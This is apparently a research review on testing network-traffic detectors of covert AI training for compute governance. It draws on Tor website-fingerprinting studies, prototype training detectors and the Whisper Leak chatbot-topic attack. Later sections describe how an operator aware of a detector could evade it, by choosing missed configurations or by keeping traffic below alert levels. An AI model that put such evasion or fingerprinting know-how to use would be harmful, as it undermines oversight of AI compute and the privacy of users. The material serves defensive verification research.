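| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data recorded | January to March 2027 |
| Test data recorded | April to September 2027, all after training |
| Recall by age of detector | 96% at one month, 91% at three, 78% at six |
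| False-positive rate by age | 0.02% at one month, 0.03% at three, 0.2% at six |
| Conditions | Named library versions, chip generation, rack size and tapped links |
| Source of labels | 60% reference cluster, 40% repeated operator jobs |
| Minimum performance | 90% recall and at most 0.05% false positives |
| Expiry | Three months after the last training recording, or at the first change in conditions |

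The certificate should expire after three months, because the detector meets both minimums at three months and fails both at six. A tester who wanted a later date would have to show that the detector still met them at, say, four months. The certificate should never extend beyond the longest gap at which the detector passed, because performance that declines smoothly for three months can still drop sharply in the fourth. In *ResAware*, Robust Fingerprinting scored 90% after one month and half that after two.

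Scheduling retests by date isn't enough, since an operator might install a new library the day after a test. The operator would have to report such changes, and the detector would need retesting before the inspector relied on it again. To catch unreported changes, the inspector could also run occasional checks with new declared training jobs. These checks would be quick but imprecise, since a detector that flagged all of 20 independent jobs could still be missing up to 14% of jobs of that kind, at 95% confidence.

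## Studies that use genuine Tor traffic

Checks with declared jobs only test a detector on work that someone ran openly. Most website fingerprinting experiments have a similar weakness, because the researchers generated the page visits with their own automated browsers. Real users' visits are hard to test on because a tester needs both the traffic an attacker would record and the site the user visited, and Tor separates the two. The operator of the first relay, called the guard, sees the user's traffic but not its destination, while the operator of the last, called the exit relay, sees the destination but not the user.

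Three research teams have partly worked around this problem. The first concluded that attacks on more than a few sites are probably infeasible in practice, but the most recent concluded that attacks remain highly effective.

### Learning labels at the exit

*Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) used labels collected at an exit relay. When someone opens a new site, Tor Browser sets aside a circuit (a path through three relays) for it, and the exit relay looks up the site's domain name. This lookup provided a correct label for a real visit. Encryption hid the rest of the address, so the label identified the site, such as example.com, but not the page.

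Their classifier, Triplet Fingerprinting, uses a neural network to convert each trace into a list of 64 numbers. Training moves the lists for visits to the same site closer together and those for different sites further apart. The classifier keeps an average list for each monitored site and assigns a new trace to the site with the nearest average, or to "unmonitored" if none is near enough. For every visit, the researchers recorded the classifier's guess before using the true label to update the average. This kept the classifier current without requiring them to store any traces.

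In one week of July 2020, Cherubin and colleagues observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored five popular sites, below 80% with 25 sites, and about 60% with 100. They suggest that an unmonitored site is more likely to resemble a monitored one when the monitored set is larger.

Accuracy varied widely between sites. On a second list, which mixed popular and obscure sites, average accuracy was also about 60%, yet the classifier missed more than three-quarters of visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared. The average was higher because of one very busy, easily recognized site, which the researchers suspect was Tor Browser checking for updates. A training detector's average accuracy could be misleading in the same way if one common kind of training run were easy to recognize.

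In April 2021, the team compared a classifier trained on automated visits with one trained on real visits. Both had to decide whether real visits went to any of five monitored sites. On the most favorable of ten randomly chosen sets of five sites, average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) was 3% for the classifier trained on automated visits and 52% for the one trained on real visits. Across the best six sets, the average precision of the classifier trained on real visits ranged from 2% to 52%.

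A real attacker would train a classifier at the exit but use it at the guard, where delays and reordering make the traces look different. To measure how much this reduces accuracy without classifying real users' traffic at the guard, the researchers sent their own automated visits through both of their relays. Moving a classifier from exit to guard lowered its accuracy from 91% to 86% with five sites and from 52% to 34% with 750 sites.

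### A reusable record of real traffic

To protect users, Cherubin and colleagues had replaced domain names with coded labels and destroyed both the key and the trained classifiers, so nobody could repeat the experiment. In *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) presented GTT23, a dataset that others could use. They ran eight exit relays over 13 weeks in 2023 and recorded 13,900,621 circuits to 1,142,115 domains.

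They compared it with 28 other datasets, nearly all of which came from automated browsers that loaded the home pages of popular sites. Real traffic was much more varied. The median circuit carried 25 cells, or at most 10.5 kilobytes, whereas more than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes, so most circuits probably did not carry a complete page. About 4% of circuits went to services other than the web. 80% of domains appeared only once, so a classifier would have no earlier visit to those domains to learn from.

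GTT23 also contains natural base rates. Among domains with at least 30 long traces, the median domain accounted for 0.05% of traces, so r was about 2,000. In two synthetic datasets designed to represent whole websites, the median shares were 1% and 0.4%, so r was about 100 and 250. A classifier with the same error rates on all three datasets would therefore have much lower precision for a typical site in GTT23.

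To protect Tor's users, Jansen and colleagues randomly discarded 80% of circuits in three of the weeks and 98% in the other ten, so that any particular circuit was unlikely to be in the data. They also turned domain names into irreversible codes, left out calendar times, and encrypted each record with a public key while keeping the private key offline. Researchers can get the data on request.

These traces are still recorded at the exit of the circuit, whereas an attacker near the user would record them at the entry. In *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024), the same team altered exit traces to look more like entry traces. Shadbeh and colleagues cite a median F1 score of only 0.35 from that work. In *CELLSHIFT*, Jansen (2026) cites two estimates of the accuracy lost by training at the exit and testing at the entry: 5–18%, and later 17%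 in the median case and 93% in the worst. To make the altered traces more realistic, Jansen estimates round-trip times from each trace and shifts its cells accordingly.

*Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor with a Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces* (Jansen, 2025) trained and tested more than 3,500 classifiers on GTT23 and suggested that studies using only synthetic data may broadly overestimate how well attacks work. But the results also depend on the choice of classifier. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, a neural network called Var-CNN was more accurate on GTT23 than Deep Fingerprinting, which Jansen had used.

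*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* points out two further limits of GTT23. The dataset is already divided into circuits, while an eavesdropper near the user has to work out where each page visit begins and ends. Because an exit relay can't identify users, the data suits research on Tor's users as a population but not on attacks against one person.

### Automated targets against a real background

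Shadbeh and colleagues took their measurements at the guard, where an attacker might be. They couldn't label real users' traffic there, so they used it only as the unmonitored background, without storing internet addresses or trying to identify destinations. For the monitored set, they loaded 103 pages at least 200 times each from their own computers in several countries. The pages came from sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular, so a background user was unlikely to visit one. The dataset contains over 800,000 traces, including those from a second round of collection.

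In the main test, they trained five attacks on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada. The background traces for testing were recorded a month after those for training. The table compares F1 scores at r = 10 with those on the laboratory data from the 2018 study that introduced Deep Fingerprinting. In the pooled test, they trained and tested the attacks on visits from both countries.

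| Attack | Information used | Laboratory | Australia to Canada | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting (2016) | Many summary features, including timing | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |
| Deep Fingerprinting (2018) | Packet directions only | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok (2019) | Directions and timing | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| Robust Fingerprinting (2023) | Packet counts in time slots | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
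| Holmes (2024) | Mostly timing-based features | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |

Across networks, Deep Fingerprinting had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2%. Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, the two newest attacks, had led the laboratory benchmark but missed almost every monitored visit, with recalls of 3% and 0.4% respectively.

The guard's operator can also separate circuits by their identification numbers, which an internet provider can't see. Without those numbers, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell only to 0.920. But the researchers had extracted the traffic from each monitored visit using start and end times recorded on their own computers, and an internet provider wouldn't have those times.

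### Why timing did not transfer

A round trip to the guard took about 223 milliseconds from the Australian computer and 68 from the Canadian one. Robust Fingerprinting's default time slots last about 44 milliseconds, so the difference of about 155 milliseconds can move a packet by three slots or more. Loading a page takes several exchanges in a row, and the shift can grow with each one. Deep Fingerprinting still worked because it ignores timing.

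To test this explanation, Shadbeh and colleagues added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds between cells in the monitored test traces. With the false-positive rate held at 0.5%, Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from 98% to 31%, while Deep Fingerprinting's fell by only about 3 percentage points. Holmes still had a recall of 79%, so this kind of delay doesn't fully explain its large drop between Australia and Canada. Even with wider time slots of 300 milliseconds, Robust Fingerprinting's recall across networks reached only 19%, compared with 94% for Deep Fingerprinting.

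Differences in where the traces were collected may also have contributed. In the Australian training data, every monitored trace came from one distant computer, while the background traces came from Tor users in many places. A classifier that used timing could have learned to treat Australian delays as a sign of a monitored page, and then rejected Canadian visits because they lacked those delays.

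Pooling the data solved both problems. With examples from both countries, a classifier could learn two timing patterns for each page, and Australian delays alone no longer marked a page as monitored. This improvement suggests that timing was useful but the original training data had too little variety. It doesn't show that pooled classifiers would work on a third network, since both test networks were also in the training data.

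In a later experiment, scores were low overall because Tor had begun to split page loads between two circuits, a change called Conflux. Robust Fingerprinting scored 0.547 on Canadian traffic after training on British visits, whose delay was only about 10 milliseconds longer, but 0.003 after training on Australian visits. This suggests that for a detector of AI training that relies on timing, a reference cluster with similar network delays might be more useful than one with the same chips.

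### Rarer visits and older classifiers

At r = 100, the results depended heavily on how much background traffic was used for training. With 2,000 background traces and 90% recall, Deep Fingerprinting had a false-positive rate of about 0.8% and a precision of 53%. With 20,000 traces, the false-positive rate fell to about 0.2%, which raised precision to 80%.

At r = 1,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. Their guard handled about 1.3 million client circuits a day, and about 1% of them passed the filters, leaving roughly 13,000 traces a day. If 13 of those were visits to monitored pages, the attacker would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag 26 others.

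A stricter threshold could improve precision. At a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, more than 71% of the monitored pages still had error rates below 25%. If recall averaged 75% at that threshold, precision at r = 1,000 would be about 60%.

To measure drift, the researchers trained the attacks on visits from Britain and tested them on new visits made from the same computer two and six months later, with new background traffic. They again calculated precision at r = 10.

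| | At the start | After 2 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting, precision | 98.5% | 91.0% | 83.6% |
| Deep Fingerprinting, recall | 95.0% | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Robust Fingerprinting, precision | 98.9% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Robust Fingerprinting, recall | 95.5% | 87.5% | 67.3% |

Robust Fingerprinting had failed on a different network, but it lost the least accuracy over time when the network stayed the same. Its F1 score fell from 0.972 to 0.754, while Deep Fingerprinting's fell from 0.967 to 0.685. Testing only for drift would therefore lead to a different choice of classifier than testing only for network differences.

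Over six months, Robust Fingerprinting's false-positive rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points from near zero. Shadbeh and colleagues regard this rise as small enough that the alarms are still mostly reliable, which is true at r = 10. At r = 100, the same rise would lower precision from at least 90% to roughly 45%.

### Why the studies disagree

Shadbeh and colleagues argue that the 2022 design put the attacker at a disadvantage. It labeled domains instead of pages, so one label could cover thousands of pages with different traffic patterns. An attacker interested in a single page, such as a guide for protesters, can load it 200 times and label every trace exactly. They also point out that the 2022 classifier had as few as ten training traces for some sites, and that it was trained on traffic seen at the exit but would be used on traffic seen at the guard. They can't tell which problem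 mattered most, because the 2022 data no longer exist.

The change of relay can't explain the fall in accuracy from 95% with five sites to under 80% with 25, because Cherubin and colleagues trained and tested those classifiers at the exit. In their 2022 test at the guard, they classified only their own automated visits, in a closed world, although the 2026 paper describes that test as having a background of real traffic. The two studies therefore differ in more than how the attacker trained.

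Domain labels remain a plausible explanation. They may even account for part of the 3% average precision after training on automated visits in 2022. That classifier learned from about ten visits to one address on each site, but people could visit any page on the site.

Real visits may also differ from automated visits to the same page, because people interrupt downloads and move on to other pages. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025), classifiers trained on scripted browsing were less than 15% accurate on human traffic. Training on other people's traffic raised accuracy to as much as 75%. The 2026 test couldn't measure such a loss of accuracy, because scripts made all of its monitored visits in both training and testing.

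Shadbeh and colleagues expect the difference to be small on Tor because Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives all its users similar settings, and because many sensitive pages rarely change. They also ran their scripts inside Tor Browser, since websites sometimes respond differently to the usual automation software, and trimmed the ends of traces to remove signs of the script closing the browser. These are good reasons to expect a smaller difference, but nobody has yet measured it at the guard.

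The 2026 study therefore measured false positives on traffic from real people but recall only on traffic from scripts. If its classifiers had partly learned to tell scripts from people, both figures would look good in the test, but the attack would miss visits by real people. This can't be the whole explanation for the high scores, because the classifiers also had to identify the right page out of 103.

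The researchers kept about 1% of circuits in the first round of collection and 0.1% in the second. This filtering is a limited problem because most of the discarded circuits had fewer than 200 cells, while the smallest monitored page produced about 300. The tiny circuits in GTT23 suggest that such traffic is normal on Tor. An attacker could discard it too, and keeping it would have made the test easier because such short traces are simple to reject. However, r refers only to the traces that remain after filtering, so a precision of 95.6% at r = 10 assumes that one in every 11 of the remaining traces is a monitored visit.

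| Study | What its design can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cherubin and colleagues | How well a classifier recognizes real visits to a domain, seen from the exit | Accuracy on particular pages, or on real users at the guard |
| GTT23 | How varied real traffic is, and how often people visit each domain | Which sites the labels stand for, or exactly what an attacker near the user would record |
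| Shadbeh and colleagues | False positives on real traffic at the guard, and recall on automated visits | Recall when real people visit the monitored pages |

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need real visits recorded near the user and labeled by page. Volunteers could supply this data, but Jansen and colleagues rejected using them for GTT23 because volunteers would be an unrepresentative sample and face additional risks.

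### An equivalent study in a data center

Testers of training detectors could run a similar study by recording background traffic on production clusters and inserting training runs at times only they know. Labels would be easier to get than on Tor because an operator's scheduling software already records which job ran on which servers. A cooperating operator could therefore label real traffic at the point where an inspector would tap it.

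The background traffic would need more checking, though, because training is common on AI clusters, whereas Shadbeh and colleagues could choose pages that hardly anyone visits. If a customer's unlabeled training job set off the detector, testers who assumed that all background work was lawful inference would count a correct detection as a false alarm. They would need to check each alarm against the scheduler's records and, if those were vague, ask the customer.

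The testers should also insert lawful jobs, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognizing the testers' software or habits. Some of the training runs should come from the operator's own engineers. The difference in recall between the engineers' runs and the testers' runs would measure how much detection depends on who runs the training, which the 2026 Tor study could not measure.

An invented plan might look like this:

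| Part of the study | Plan |
|---|---|
| Sites | Six production clusters belonging to three operators, with different network delays |
| Background | Four weeks of customers' traffic per cluster in each round |
| Inserted by testers | 20 training runs and 20 lawful jobs per cluster in each round, each on 64 chips for six hours |
| Inserted by operators' engineers | Ten ordinary training runs per cluster in each round |
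| Training and test data | Train on five clusters and test on the sixth, then repeat with data from all six pooled |
| Drift | New rounds after two and six months, without retraining |
| Reported results | Recall for each source of training runs, false positives for each kind of lawful work, and precision at r = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 |

The testers' jobs would use about 276,000 chip-hours over the three rounds, or roughly $830,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The engineers' runs would cost little extra if the operator needed to do that work anyway.

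The study should also measure how accurate the detector is when taps cover only some of the links. Coverage can matter a lot under Conflux, which splits a page's traffic across two Tor circuits. When Shadbeh and colleagues could observe only one of the two circuits, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell to 0.379, though they also used a newer set of pages. They then slowed the competing guards by 128 milliseconds, which led Tor to send more of each page through their own guard. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, recall rose from 19% to 74%, mainly because they now recorded the beginning of more page loads. In a data center, testers could record every link between groups of servers and then give the detector only half of the links. They should repeat the test with different halves, since a few links may carry most of the gradients.

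Testers should finalize any filter before the test, report how much traffic it removes, and count an inserted training run as missed if the filter discards it.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect than on Tor because the metadata itself can be valuable. For example, the size of each gradient exchange can reveal roughly how many parameters a model has. Replacing customer names with codes wouldn't hide that, and rescaling the traffic would remove information the detector may need.

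The raw traces should therefore stay in the building. The developers of a detector could hand over a finished version, and the testers would run it there on an isolated machine. Only totals would leave, such as the number of false alarms for each kind of work. To use data from five clusters for training, the classifier would have to be trained at each site in turn, with only the updated classifier moving to the next. Before it left a site, the operators would have to check that it hadn't memorized anything confidential.

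Even totals could expose a customer if, for example, only one customer ran weather simulations, so the testers might have to combine rare kinds of work across several operators. They should also store the encrypted traces for a fixed period, with the operator and an independent body each holding part of the key. Another team could then rerun a disputed test, which nobody can do with the 2022 Tor study.

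## Prototype detectors of AI workloads that read network traffic

The tests published so far are much simpler. Sarbakysh and Moskvin designed their prototype to check compliance with an agreement about AI. Cloud engineers built some of the other detectors to find slow training jobs, and security researchers built the rest to find out what an eavesdropper could learn.

### Training and inference between two servers

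Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their experiments in July 2026 or shortly before, on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two NVIDIA A100 chips. A program on each server reported the network counters every 15 seconds, and they mostly used five-minute averages. They fine-tuned two language models to represent forbidden training, and generated text, images and video to represent lawful inference.

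| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 3.7B | 1–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training of Llama 3.1 8B | None most of the time, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Generating text with Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Loading a model | Briefly above 1 MB/s |

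The researchers wanted to check whether image and video services send enough data to look like training. Image services produced the most traffic of any kind of inference. Video services produced less because each clip takes so much computing that the servers rarely have anything to send.

The low-communication run used DiLoCo and synchronized the two servers only once every 500 steps. This cut the data sent between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The prototype still detected the run because every exchange pushed traffic to at least 150 times the alert level of 1 MB/s.

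### Where the alert level came from

The prototype raises an alert when traffic stays above 1 MB/s or totals more than 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose these thresholds mainly from the runs in the table, and partly by looking at the graphs, then tested them on the same runs. The result shows that thresholds can separate these workloads, but it doesn't measure how often they would misclassify others.

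The workloads were also too few to estimate a false-positive rate. The three kinds of inference raised no alarms once the models had loaded. Even if they were a random sample of lawful work, the true rate could be as high as 63%, since at that rate three workloads would still have about a 5% chance (0.37³) of raising no alarms.

Both alert levels look too low for a busy service. A limit of 2 GB an hour allows an average of 556 kB/s, so a server that generated images at the 700 kB/s peak for an hour would exceed it. The researchers' estimate for 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, about 1.4 MB/s, is above both levels. They expect some operators to negotiate a higher limit by showing that their inference needs it. For model loading, they suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending each model through a server that the inspector trusts to check it first.

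The text model also fitted on one server, so only prompts and answers had to cross the link. If an operator split a larger model across two servers, the first server might pass 8,192 two-byte numbers to the second for every token. At 1,000 tokens per second, that is about 16 MB/s, or 16 times the alert level. An inspector could avoid this false alarm by measuring only the traffic that leaves the whole group of servers holding one copy of the model. But Scher and Thiergart point out that if these groups are too small, slow outside links would prevent inference with large models as well as training.

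Sarbakysh and Moskvin left out companies' experiments, non-AI programs, reinforcement learning, LoRA, and inference that uses KV caching or splits a model across many servers. Tests of detectors that use other signals include some of these workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers LoRA and non-AI programs, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements from the chips.

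### Reconstructing training from switch records

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with far more chips in *LLMPrism*. Their software has run since October 2024 on a cloud platform that rents chips for training language models. Customers keep their settings private, so when a job slows down, the platform's engineers can't see what it was doing. They do have records from the network switches, which list each data flow's start time, duration and size, and which chips it connected.

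LLMPrism turns these records into a timeline:

1. It groups the chips that exchange data with one another, and merges groups that occupy the same servers. It treats each resulting group as one training job.
2. It works out why each pair of chips communicates. Chips that hold successive parts of a model pass intermediate results in flows of a single size. Chips that combine gradients send flows of several sizes.
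3. It marks the end of each gradient exchange as the end of a training step.

On a cluster of 2,880 chips, the software found 19 jobs from one minute of traffic, and the people running those jobs confirmed the result. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it also needed only one minute of traffic to correctly identify the purpose of the communication between every pair of chips. For one 1,024-chip job, the researchers compared the timeline with logs from the training software and found an error of less than 0.3%.

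However, these results come from a platform that carried training. The first step labels any group of communicating chips as a training job, so it would also give that label to a weather simulation or a chatbot that runs on several servers. This is reasonable for engineers who already know their customers are training models, but it means the perfect scores don't measure how often the software would mistake other work for training.

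The second step might be more useful to an inspector. A model served in a pipeline would pass along intermediate results but would have no gradients to combine, so the software might find no gradient pairs in its traffic. But inference can also produce flows of varied sizes, such as when servers transfer KV caches for prompts of different lengths. Someone would have to test whether the software mistakes these flows for gradients.

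LLMPrism could already help check declared training, because an inspector could compare the number of chips and the length of each step with the operator's declaration. An operator who declared a 256-chip job but ran it on 1,024 chips would be easy to catch if the switch records were genuine.

The study also shows how much more traffic a production system carries than two servers do. During gradient exchanges, traffic on the platform normally ran at 100–180 gigabits per second, or about 12–22 GB/s, whereas the two-server prototype's 1–3 GB/s is an average that includes pauses. In *SAKURAONE*, the switches for one section of the cluster exchanged 45 GB/s with their servers at the peak of one job and 255–627 GB/s around the peak of another, although a smaller job contributed to the second figure.

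### Classifiers trained on a fixed list of programs

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA chips in the same machine. A tap between servers would miss this traffic. A spy program on one chip repeatedly sent small amounts of data over the link, and these transfers took longer when another program was using the link. In some tests, the spy program also read NVIDIA's counters of the data sent.

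The researchers recorded 18 programs 50 times each. Eight of the programs simulated molecules and ten trained neural networks. The researchers used 80% of the recordings to train classifiers and 20% to test them. With two chips, the best classifier had an F1 score of 97.8% and recognized about 176 of the 180 test recordings. With eight chips on the same cloud service, the best score was 85.4%, or 73.4% without the counters. This decline is discouraging because a covert training run might use thousands of chips.

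Every test recording came from a program that was also in the classifier's training data. The neural networks were all being trained, so the experiment can't show whether NVLink traffic distinguishes training from inference. The molecular simulations are a useful addition because few other traffic studies include scientific computing, but a classifier that recognizes these eight simulations may not recognize others. The test also used P100 and V100 chips, which are older than the A100.

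Other researchers have studied federated learning, in which devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to a central server. Its traffic is somewhat like DiLoCo's, because the devices train independently between exchanges.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, tried to distinguish convolutional neural networks trained on images from recurrent neural networks trained on a series of sunspot measurements. They trained their classifiers on 16 recordings and tested them on 23. One classifier labelled all 23 correctly, and two others made one mistake each. With 23 tests, a classifier whose true accuracy is 88% could still get a perfect score, and Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that the small dataset probably led to overfitting. The server and all the devices were programs on a single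 PC.

Together with three other researchers, they later used Wi-Fi and three different devices. In Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, the classifiers also faced types of network that were absent from their training data:

| | Only known types | Unfamiliar types included |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, precision | 98.5% | 85.0% |
| Convolutional networks, recall | 100% | 100% |
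| Recurrent networks, precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recurrent networks, recall | 96.2% | 80.0% |

Some unfamiliar networks caused false alarms because their traffic resembled that of a convolutional network. The researchers didn't calculate how such false alarms would affect detection when targets are rare. If the test had contained equal numbers of convolutional and other networks, a precision of 85% would imply a false-positive rate of about 18%. At r = 100, only about 5% of alarms would then be correct.

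*Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, by Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to an inspector's task. They distinguished federated learning from inference with 100% accuracy, using traffic among three small computers. But they used an image classifier and a recurrent network for learning and a different model, the object detector YOLO, for inference, so a program that only recognized YOLO would also have scored 100%.

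Oyaniyi and colleagues argue that the perfect score isn't an artifact of the lab, because learning and inference naturally produce different network traffic. They may well be right, since only learning requires devices to send back changes to a model. They could test this by training YOLO and using the other two models for inference, without retraining the classifier.

### Chatbot topics at 10,000 to one

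Unlike these studies, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, estimated precision for a very rare target. They studied whether an eavesdropper could identify the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation. Chatbots often send an answer in small pieces as they generate it, so an eavesdropper can record each piece's size and timing.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested 28 chatbots. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each version 100 times. They used 11,716 unrelated Quora questions as background. In each trial, they kept 20 versions of the target question out of training so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the traffic from particular wordings. They also shuffled all the questions so the time of recording couldn't reveal the topic.

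With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, projected precision was 100% at recalls of 5–20% for 17 of the 28 chatbots. For eight of these, it was still 100% at a recall of 50%.

These percentages seem to be based on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 questions. Several chatbots had a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which by the formula for precision corresponds to one false alarm in about that many conversations. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that none of them caused a false alarm.

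The researchers saw no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At r = 10,000 and 5% recall, precision could then be as low as 0.4%. To show that precision was at least 90%, they would have needed about 5.4 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm. They describe the figures as projections and recommend interpreting them conservatively.

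Their other main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is even less informative about rare targets because it comes from tests with similar numbers of target and unrelated conversations. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, the area was 90%, but the projected precision at 5% recall was 1.1%.

The background questions may also have been too easy to tell apart from the one about money laundering. They covered subjects such as rainbows and coding courses, while a question about whether tax evasion is legal might get a more similar answer. Still, McDonald and Bar Or stated the ratio and kept some versions of the question for testing, which makes their claim much easier to check than a single accuracy figure would be.

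Their attack is also relevant to where an inspector puts taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that reports of traffic volume don't disclose personal information. This is probably true of five-minute averages, but a tap at the edge of a data center that recorded every packet could reveal what some users were discussing.

### Why a large gap in volume is stronger evidence

Researchers tested the two-server prototype on very few workloads, but its result is more convincing than a perfect score from a classifier that learned a subtle pattern. This is partly because they predicted the gap in traffic between training and other workloads before measuring it, since only training requires copies of a model to exchange gradients. The amount of data depends on the number of parameters and how often the copies exchange gradients, so an inspector can estimate a larger model's traffic.

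By contrast, the classifiers in the federated-learning studies learned their own patterns from small datasets. Those patterns might come from the type of network, but they might also come from the training data, the device or the recording software. Nobody can calculate how these patterns would change in a cluster of 10,000 chips.

A large gap between inference and training traffic also leaves room for error. In the two-server test, any alert level between 700 kB/s and 150 MB/s would have separated inference from the spikes of low-communication training, except during model loading. A level of 10 MB/s would be almost 15 times as high as the image peaks and a fifteenth as high as the spikes, so a new software library that doubled or halved the traffic would not move either across it. Choosing the level from the same runs used to test it is therefore less of a problem than it would be for a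 classifier with thousands of adjustable settings.

*FLARE* offers some direct evidence that coarse measurements transfer better than detailed ones. One version of its convolutional-network classifier used only summaries of a whole recording, such as packets per second and average packet size. Its F1 score fell from 97% to 93% when unfamiliar networks appeared. Another version used a detailed breakdown of packet sizes and the first and last packets of each recording, and its score fell from 88% to 51%.

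An inspector can also limit traffic volume. Scher and Thiergart want limits that would make a large training run take around 100 times as long. The 10 terabytes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's ordinary training run would take 116 days to send at 1 MB/s, compared with less than an hour and a half at the 2 GB/s they measured. Amodo has separately built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit the traffic of each tray of chips.

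### What could narrow the gap

The ratio of 100,000 compares ordinary training with text generation, and other pairs are closer. For example, the spikes of the low-communication run were only about 200 times as high as the image peaks. If that run lasted as long as the ordinary one, its traffic averaged around 20 MB/s, which is less than 30 times the image peaks.

If the two servers had spread their 100 GB evenly over 51 hours, traffic would have stayed below both alert levels. A two-day delay may be acceptable for a small model, but at 2 GB an hour, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take 28 days.

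But inspectors couldn't keep such a low limit for a large group of chips, because lawful traffic grows with the number of chips. The volume of gradients leaving the group stays the same, since the chips can combine them internally first. The next table extends Sarbakysh and Moskvin's assumptions for DeepSeek-R1, with ten seconds per training step, to a group of 9,000 chips, about the size of Google's largest pods.

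| Average traffic leaving the group | 72 chips | 9,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 1.4 MB/s | 180 MB/s |
| Ordinary training | 270 GB/s | 270 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, one exchange every 500 steps | 540 MB/s | 540 MB/s |
| DiLoCo compared with serving | About 370 times | 3 times |

The numbers are rough, and a larger group might finish each step sooner, which would increase its training traffic. But the ratio is only 3, so an error in the assumptions could erase the difference. An inspector could still look for the bursts or check whether similar amounts of data flow in both directions, but would then rely more on the shape of the traffic than on its volume.

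Better training methods would narrow the gap further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that recent low-communication methods undermine the main assumption behind bandwidth limits, because they achieve comparable results while exchanging far less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected only a basic version of DiLoCo and don't know whether someone could train a dangerous model with much less traffic. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect if copies of the model rarely exchanged gradients.

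The gap could also shrink if lawful services send more data. The image test ran at one request every two seconds. If traffic grew in proportion, a link carrying 50 requests a second would reach peaks of 70 MB/s, about half the height of the smallest low-communication spikes. Inspectors therefore need measurements from large services as well as from more training methods.

### Which tests each study ran

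None of these studies trained a detector and then measured its accuracy on traffic recorded months later. LLMPrism had been in use for six months when its developers described it, but they didn't report how its accuracy changed over that time.

| Study | Year | Unfamiliar workloads in the test | Base rate | How the test data differed from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2026 | No | Not considered | Same runs used to choose and judge the alert level |
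| Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | No, only training jobs | Not considered | Fixed rules, so no training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | No | Not considered | New recordings of the same 18 programs |
| Shuvo and Hossain | 2025 | No | Not considered | New recordings on the same PC |
| Shuvo and colleagues | 2025 | Yes, other types of network | Not considered | New types of network in the open-world test |
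| Oyaniyi and colleagues | Undated | No | Not considered | New samples from the same devices and models |
| McDonald and Bar Or | 2025 | Yes, unrelated questions | Projected to 10,000 to one | New wordings of the target question |

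## Tests in which the operator tries to avoid detection

None of those detectors was tested against an operator who had studied the detector and adapted to it. The closest test was the low-communication run between two servers, but that run used a basic version of a published training method and was not designed to stay below the prototype's alert level.

Recall is an average over a collection of training runs. If the operators of those runs were not trying to avoid detection, recall estimates how often the detector catches training done in the usual ways. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can choose how to train. Suppose a detector catches training in 98 of 100 common configurations. Its recall on runs from cooperative operators is 98%, but an operator with a copy of the detector can try all 100 configurations and use one of the two it misses. Recall on that operator's training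 is then zero in every window, however long the run lasts.

### Website defenses that retraining defeated

In website fingerprinting, the person under observation may also try to avoid detection by using a defense, software that adds dummy packets, delays real ones or splits the traffic across several paths to make pages harder to tell apart. Several defenses looked strong in their designers' tests, mainly because the classifiers were outdated or had been trained on the wrong traffic.

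Mathews, Holland and colleagues retested nine defenses on 95 websites in *A Critical Evaluation of Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2023). They applied each defense to the training traces as well as the test traces, because an attacker who knows about a defense can train on defended traffic. The table lists five of the nine.

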